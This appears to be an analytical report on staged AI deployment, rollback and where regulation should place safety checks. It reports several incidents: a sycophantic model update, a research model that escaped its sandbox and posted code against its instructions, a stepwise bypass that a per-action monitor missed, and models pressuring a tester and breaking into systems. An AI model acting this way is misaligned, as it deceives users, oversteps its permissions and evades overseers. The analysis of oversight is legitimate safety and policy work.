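Somebody also has to recognise the failure. Software can count crashes as they happen, but a wrong answer that looks right may go unnoticed. Suppose users report 1 in 20 failures, and staff start investigating after three reports. For the fault that occurs once in 20,000 uses, the third report comes after about 60 failures on average. That takes 12 days in the canary, but would take less than three hours if everyone had the new version.

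In this example, the canary reduces the number of failures only after the investigation begins. If staff need two more days to confirm the fault and withdraw the version, about 10 more failures will occur in the canary, compared with 1,000 after a full release.

The canary also has to run long enough for reports to arrive. If the company had planned to release the version to everyone after three days, it would have had only about a 4% chance of receiving three reports by then. There was a 99% chance of a failure on the first day, but the company would probably still have released the version.

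Google recommends running a canary release in several stages. The first should be small and rely on clear signs such as crashes, while later stages can include more users and measures that need more data. A canary should also last at least as long as the system takes to finish one task. A chatbot may answer in a few seconds, but an agent that works on a task for three days needs a canary of at least three days.

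A small canary release limits how many people a fault affects, but it doesn't make each failure less serious. If an agent deletes a customer's only copy of their data, that customer loses just as much whether 1% or 100% of users have the new version. If the canary and control groups share a database, the new version can also damage the records of people who never used it. A canary release can also miss a security weakness because the attacker who would have found it isn't in the canary group.

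The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). The estimate is for ordinary software rather than AI systems, and even there, other safeguards would have to deal with the remaining three-quarters.

### A comparison trial that gave the wrong answer

A comparison trial, or A/B test, also divides users between two versions, but mainly to find out which is better. OpenAI relied partly on such a trial before it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions.

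OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

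OpenAI had to choose between the positive measurements and the testers' unease, and it launched the update. It reversed the decision within days:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to roll out the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** The rollout was complete.
- **Sunday 27 April:** Early use and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it.
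- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The GPT‑4o update reached everyone before staff understood the sycophancy problem, so a slower rollout would have exposed fewer people.

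A larger trial might not have helped. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. The trial also measured thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to score well on these measures, and adding users would only have made the scores more precise.

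The testers gave the best warning, but their unease was hard to act on. People who try many versions of a model often feel that something is slightly wrong, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often such feelings turned out to matter. It now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an opt-in early phase for some updates, so that the people who bear the risk will be volunteers.

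OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users had little reason to suspect that ChatGPT's encouragement was less reliable than it had been the week before. The rollback restored the old model but could not undo decisions people had already made on the new one's advice.

### GPT-2 and the release by size

In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, much more slowly. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so the company could study the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the next.

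| Month in 2019 | Size released (parameters) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Four outside organisations studied GPT-2, some with access to versions not yet public. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the second size, 6.72 for the third and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made the company more willing to publish the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed, using four ideologies, that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

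OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had gone further. GPT-2 may not have been very useful for such purposes, or the people most able to misuse it may not have discussed their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to monitor.

The delay could gain only a limited amount of time, because other groups were replicating GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had done so. OpenAI also couldn't take back a size once it had published the weights, so if the third size had caused serious harm, the company could only have held back the fourth.

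GPT-2 now looks harmless, but the company didn't know that in advance. Staging the release also let outsiders study the model before its full release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends using this period for independent audits and letting a neutral board choose who gets early access. If the company chooses instead, auditors may worry that it will exclude them from the next model if they publish unflattering results. A board could also choose a wider range of testers, but even then a staged release might not reveal every use.

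### Mythos Preview and chosen partners

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had firmer evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says more than 40 others received access.

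OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to learn how people might misuse it. Anthropic already had a good idea of how its model might be misused, and mainly wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The defenders were now finding flaws faster than they could check, report and repair them.

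Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would end the partners' head start. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that pass some queries to a weaker model. Anthropic made these safeguards overcautious so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Selected partners received Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

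This restriction was temporary at first but has become a permanent division by type of user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Restricted access works only if every partner keeps the model secure. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Admitting more defenders therefore makes it more likely that an attacker also gets access, and the people whose software the attacker targets have no say in who receives the model.

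### A pause and return inside OpenAI

The long-running research model that OpenAI tried out with a limited group of staff had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes got out. It could also bypass a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so a monitor that judged one action at a time would miss the bypass. Testers had designed the existing tests for models that worked for shorter periods, so the tests did not cover these failures.

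One failure had effects outside the company. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit code publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the code.

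OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. No harm seems to have followed, and the contest benefited. But if the code had contained confidential information, closing the submission would not have undone the disclosure.

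OpenAI suspended staff access and made four kinds of change:

- It turned the failures into new tests. Models that did better on these also behaved more safely in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

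OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one of these, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but it was not trivial. A replay also doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

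OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It published this account on 20 July and disclosed the Hugging Face incident the next day. That incident had begun in tests without this kind of monitoring. OpenAI had fixed the setting where it found the problem, but similar behaviour had caused more serious harm in another.

### What a company cannot take back

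A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer almost at once and restore it later. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it and Mythos 5 for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the US government had ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals. The order had nothing to do with a faulty update. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

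A developer cannot reverse the release of open weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, copy them and retrain them. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but the people it most needs to stop have no reason to switch. The developer also cannot monitor what they do, so it may not learn of any harm they cause.

A leak can prevent a developer from staging a release as planned. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Any rollback plan for a powerful model therefore needs to cover the security of its weights.

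If a model's weights will be public, developers have to take precautions before release. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed hacking material from the training data.

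Removing training data has an advantage over a filter, because someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out. But a person with suitable data and enough computing power could try to teach the model what Moonshot removed.

A developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them, which makes the release risky but also protects users. If Anthropic's customers had been using a downloaded model in June, nobody could have taken it away from them. People can also adapt open models to purposes the developer has neglected, such as languages with few written texts. These benefits more easily justify the risk when a model's worst plausible failure is small.

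### Is it safe to learn from deployment?

OpenAI's general approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to give a system to a limited group, learn from what goes wrong and make improvements before expanding access. The main argument for it is that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. For example, OpenAI found the long-running model's failures through use, and could pause the model because few people had it. Releasing models in steps also gives other people time to adapt, which is one reason OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly.

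The approach assumes that the company will survive its mistakes and can correct them, as in the low-stakes settings that Christiano describes. Suppose a company needs to see 20 failures before it understands a problem. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the risk across all 20 is about 2%. If the chance is 1 in 20, the risk is about 64%, and the company will probably cause irreversible harm before it understands the problem.

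Engineers normally improve a technology by studying its failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this approach will eventually fail for AI. If a system capable of overpowering humanity tries to do so, nobody will be left to study the failure. Developers would have to rely on methods tested only on weaker systems, and those methods would have to work the first time.

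The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi in 2026, sees more value in iteration, because improving models a little at a time produces warnings while the damage is still small. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and publishing what had happened, but objected to how it had responded to the warning. Better monitoring catches more attempts to get around restrictions, but a model that still pursues its task at any cost will keep making them. Each repair may then last only until a more capable model finds a way around it.

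Repeated repairs could make the problem harder to see. If a company trains a model until a warning sign disappears, the model may have lost the bad tendency or may only have learned not to show it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes Soares making a similar criticism of Mythos Preview. Yudkowsky compared the model's good results to those of a clever candidate in an ethics exam who can work out what the examiners want to read.

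In response to critics, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon said it was a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this somewhat slowed its own progress. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called for careful measurement, monitoring and openness rather than alarm or complacency. Drake Thomas of Anthropic agreed with the critics that current safety methods would not be good enough for a superhuman system, but disagreed that the alignment of current models is meaningless.

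These replies do not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. Roon's point shows that a company will sometimes pause when it can see a problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a failure that leaves no time to pause. A stronger reply is that each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so the first one able to cause a catastrophe should resemble models that researchers have already studied. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that even a small increase in ability can matter greatly if it gives a model its first real chance of succeeding. A model that behaved well because it had no such chance might then behave differently.

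The cases so far cannot settle this dispute, because neither GPT-4o nor OpenAI's long-running model could have caused the kind of catastrophe at issue. OpenAI recovered from the problems with both, which is good evidence that iteration works for recoverable failures. But OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' warning, which shows a weakness that matters even without a catastrophe.

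If a future model could cause such a catastrophe, limiting its public release might come too late. Mowshowitz thinks the most important decision about Mythos Preview may have been to let Anthropic's staff use it widely. If that model or a more capable successor were dangerously misaligned, he writes, "an internal deployment could already be fatal". A canary release to 1% of the public would not protect against that, because staff would already have been using the model.

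## Is public release the right place to draw the safety line?

A safety line is the point a company must not pass until it shows that its product is safe enough. For most products, that point is sale. Car makers run crash tests and medical device makers run clinical trials before customers get the product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that many AI companies' safety policies follow the same pattern. METR argues that this doesn't suit AI, because a powerful model can put the public at risk while only its developer has it.

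Neither side wants to drop the checks before release. They disagree about whether those should be the first serious checks.

### The case for release

Release greatly increases how much a model is used, and it gives access to people who want the model to misbehave. METR accepts that tests before release can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction. It calls such tests probably necessary, though not sufficient.

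Another argument for drawing the line at public release is consent. Staff know that they are using an experimental system, and their employer can train them and withdraw the model. Customers have less information, and people affected by their use may not know that an AI system is involved. But a model used only inside a company can still put outsiders at risk without their consent. In AISI's test, for example, Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer who hadn't agreed to any such risk to approve malicious code.

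The most practical argument for drawing the line at public release is that a release is easy to identify. It has a date, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that it also produces user reports, outside research and press coverage, whether or not the company cooperates. Inside a company, a model may move gradually from experiments to daily work, without any single moment that a regulator could call deployment. A duty that starts at deployment would then be hard to enforce, because nobody could prove when it began.

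Drawing the line before public release would also burden experiments that never affect anyone outside the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a related debate about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Those who prefer to regulate uses argue that developers need freedom to experiment without licences and detailed technical standards. Their opponents would rather put the burden on developers and leave users free.

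### The case for an earlier line

A company's strongest model is usually one the public can't use yet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two examples: OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

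Internal models can also have access to more valuable resources. Kwon and Casper note that an internal research system might write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems, which a public chatbot can't do on the company's machines. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research.

The number of users isn't enough to determine which system's failures will do more harm. Suppose a public assistant and an internal agent each fail once in 100,000 requests. The public makes 10 million requests a day and each failure costs £20, so the expected loss is £2,000 a day. Staff make only 20,000 requests a day, so the internal agent fails once every five days on average. If each failure corrupts a training run worth £1 million, the expected loss is £200,000 a day. At these rates, internal use has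 the higher expected loss whenever an internal failure costs more than £10,000. The example leaves out attackers, who would raise the public failure rate.

Some internal failures could also affect later models. Delaney and colleagues list ways a misaligned model or a malicious employee could cause this, such as poisoning training data, altering the training code or corrupting the AI graders that judge a new model's work. This sabotage could build up over time and be hard to detect. A check at release might then rely on tests that the sabotage had already affected.

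METR's other concerns are theft and misuse by staff. If a company stops using a model, the risks of use end, but somebody could still steal the weights. Delaney and colleagues add that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and may be harder. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to secure the weights as soon as they exist, but it is weaker evidence that internal use is more dangerous than release. Still, a thief who took an unreleased model might get abilities that nobody outside the company had prepared for.

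Drawing the safety line at public release also gives companies a reason not to release. A company may already want to keep a model that speeds up AI research away from competitors. If the main safety duties begin only when outsiders get access, the company can also avoid those duties by keeping the model for itself.

### What companies said about their internal safeguards

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies what they required before giving a new model to most of their staff. Their answers varied widely.

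In the later round of answers, which the Future of Life Institute collected in late 2025, three companies said when outside evaluators had finished their safety tests. One said the evaluators finished before broad internal deployment, and another said they finished after. The third said they had finished only some tests beforehand, covering hacking, scheming and the model's awareness of its own situation.

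Three companies also described what testing they required for internal use. One had no formal requirements, and another required the same effort as for external deployment. The third, OpenAI, referred to its Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical models and said it had no such model at the time.

Two companies said they gave access to helpful-only models only to staff with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. One of them also kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. In the Future of Life Institute's July round, one company had reported much more extensive safeguards, including live monitoring that could edit suspicious outputs, while another had reported only keeping records.

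These are the companies' own descriptions, and a listed safeguard may work badly. They also predate the incidents of 2026, after which OpenAI and Anthropic extended their monitoring. But the answers show that, as recently as 2025, a company could give most of its staff access to a model before outside testers had finished testing it.

### How the laws define release and deployment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To "deploy" one means to make it available to a third party. The definition excludes a company's own use and access given to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate or develop the model. Restricted access for customers still counts, so a model can be deployed under the law well before its public release.

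The law deals with internal use separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

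The final text of New York's RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines "deploy" the same way and imposes nearly the same duties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Lawmakers in both states had considered stricter rules for internal use. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have banned a developer from using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early RAISE bill in the New York State Senate counted a company's own use as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation. SB 53 at first required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. Amendments replaced this with the confidential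 summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market" from "putting into service". Placing on the market means first supplying an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service includes a company's own use, but the term applies only to AI systems, not to models alone, and only to use in the EU. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

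Kwon and Casper think that the Act nevertheless covers most internal use of general-purpose models in the EU. Their argument has three steps:

1. A company that gives a model tools and connects it to its own systems has built an AI system, and using it for real work puts that system into service.
2. An explanatory recital in the Act treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market.
3. The research exemption covers only systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, so it shouldn't cover a model that helps to develop commercial products.

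They acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested, and Delaney and colleagues also find that the Act applies less clearly to internal use than the American laws do. The first step seems especially weak for an American company. If only its staff in California use the model, it isn't obvious that any use takes place in the EU.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, according to Kwon and Casper. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must also protect against insider threats, including models that carry out sabotage or copy themselves out of the company. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models. But the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places it on the market. Until then, regulators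 mainly have the company's general safety framework.

The Act also has a category between development and the market, called "testing in real-world conditions", for temporary tests outside a laboratory. These tests count as neither of the two events if the company meets certain conditions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the category to more high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, and left the definitions of both events unchanged. The category accounts for the effect a test can have on real people before anything is on sale, but it is meant for high-risk systems with a particular purpose, so it does little for a general-purpose model that staff use for everything.

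### One model under these laws

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion starts training a frontier model in March 2027. Its staff begin to rely on the model in June, selected American customers get it in August, and everyone else, including people in the EU, gets it in September. The company has signed the EU code. The main duties would begin as follows.

| Step | California and New York | European Union |
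|---|---|---|
| Training, March | The company must have a published framework and follow it, including its rules for securing unreleased weights. It must report critical safety incidents | The code expects the company to assess risks during development |
| Staff use, June | The framework must cover a review before extensive internal use. The regular confidential summaries must cover any assessment of the risks | Disputed, and harder to establish if nobody in the EU uses the model |
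| Selected customers, August | This is deployment, so the company must publish a transparency report by the day they get access | The company has not yet placed the model on the EU market |
| General release, September | No new transparency report, unless the company has substantially modified the model | The company places the model on the market and owes the AI Office a detailed report |

None of these steps requires a regulator's approval or proof that the model is safe. The American laws require a company to describe its approach, follow it and avoid misleading statements, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for the approach itself.

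The duties for internal use also have gaps. Neither state defines "extensively", so in June the company could describe the first few hundred staff users as a trial. Also, if the company sends a summary every 13 weeks and starts using a model on a random date, there is only a 46% chance (6 in 13) that a summary falls due within the next six weeks. A regulator could easily learn about a model like Mythos Preview from the public announcement before receiving a summary.

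A model may also change between summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February with new training and tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria.

Incident reports would reveal some problems sooner. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but both allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident in either state only if it causes death or injury. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could probably have counted only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

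The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July 2026, would drop the injury requirement, so loss of control would be enough. It also defines deployment as access for third parties, but it would require large developers' frameworks to cover the decision to use a model internally. Licensed outside organisations would assess how well the very largest developers manage catastrophic risk.

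It is less clear whether regulators can trust what companies tell them. Kwon and Casper object that the states receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent way to check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) agrees that outsiders can hardly confirm a report without access, but says developers have only weak incentives to mislead. It mentions a partial remedy, METR's 2026 assessment of internal risk, which was the first to cover several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine their strongest internal models, but a company with more to hide could decline.

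### Driverless cars in California

California already requires driverless car companies to get a separate permit for each step from testing to live use. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, when members of the public can use the cars. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

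Separate permits let the department move a company back one or two steps. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit for testing with safety drivers.

Testing a car on public roads requires a permit because the car can injure people who aren't customers. The same test on a private track doesn't need one. For an AI model, a sealed sandbox is a reasonable equivalent of the track, and a connection to the internet or to live company systems is closer to the road. AISI's exercise had open internet access, so by this standard it was a road test.

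Anthropic didn't intend to connect its models to the internet, so it would never have applied for a permit. A rule requiring companies to check the sandbox first would have been more useful. A regulator can also see a car on a public road and hear about a collision, whereas Anthropic's models entered several organisations' systems without the organisations noticing.

### Lines based on capability, access or reversibility

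A capability line would require evidence of safety once a model can do something dangerous, whoever is using it. The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could serve this purpose. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model deceives people only in narrow situations set up by testers. In the middle tier it can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory and applies the framework to internal use in only "some cases".

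A company can't avoid this line by delaying release. But it has to train a model before it can measure what the model can do, and a model that can reliably avoid detection might also hide its abilities in a test. METR therefore wants companies to forecast capabilities before training, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest.

Lawmakers have used computing power as a proxy for a model's ability because a company knows the figure in advance. It is a rough guide, since better methods can produce the same ability with less computing. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't use that power to cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

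An access line would depend on what a model can reach. A company might have to justify connecting a model for the first time to the internet, to live code or to the systems that train other models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* already sorts its plans into internal, limited and controlled deployment, closed release and open release. Those categories mainly concern who gets the model, while an access line would also depend on what the model can change.

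Access is easier to check than capability, because credentials and network connections either work or they don't. A rule based on access also fits the incidents of 2025 and 2026 well. The agents that deleted databases were working for customers on models already available to the public, while several of the models that broke into other organisations' systems were unreleased. In both groups, the harm began when an agent could reach something live. But access tends to grow gradually, and owners may not know how much they have given. Crane, for example, thought PocketOS's token was for managing web domains. The rule would have to count everything a credential allows, including permissions that nobody meant to grant.

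If the safety line were based on reversibility, developers would need the strongest evidence before taking a step that nobody can undo, most clearly publishing open weights. They would need less for a trial with a few customers, which they can stop. METR argues that training is also harder to reverse than use or release, because the weights can still be stolen after training stops. Deleting the weights would remove that risk only if nobody had already copied them.

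This line focuses effort where people are least likely to be able to learn from mistakes, but it requires them to know in advance what they can undo. All three owners of the deleted databases were wrong about that for a time. Sabotage of a later model would be worse in this respect, because the company might never discover it, even though it could in principle retrain the model.

Of the three, an access line would have applied to the most cases so far, and companies could adopt it with tools they already have. It would still miss a public chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, because the chatbot can do that without access to anything. That danger depends on what information the model can provide and who can use it, so release needs its own check even if an earlier one exists.

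### Keeping the strongest models inside

A company may never release some of its models. Delaney and colleagues point out that such models would miss the outside testing and public scrutiny that come with a launch.

If companies withhold the models that speed up their own research the most, the gap between internal and public models could widen. Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models would then become more dangerous and harder for outsiders to see, and that thieves would have more reason to steal them.

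Using a model only inside the company removes hostile customers and greatly reduces the number of uses, so it may well be safer than release. But the harm from each failure stays the same or gets worse, because staff give the model access to code and research that no customer could give it. If a model is hard to contain in a test, the company also has less reason to trust it with building its successor.

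Keeping a model internal also has drawbacks for people outside the company. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to repair their software, which defenders can't do with a model they have no access to. METR objects to a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems, and argues that to prepare for such systems, the public needs to know what they can do. For example, people who know that a model can produce a photorealistic image of any scene can be suitably wary of images.

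A capability line would apply to such a model as soon as tests revealed the danger, an access line would apply when staff first connected it to live systems, and a release line would never apply. Under SB 53, the company would have to manage the risks of internal use and send the state its confidential summaries, but it would never have to publish a transparency report on the model.
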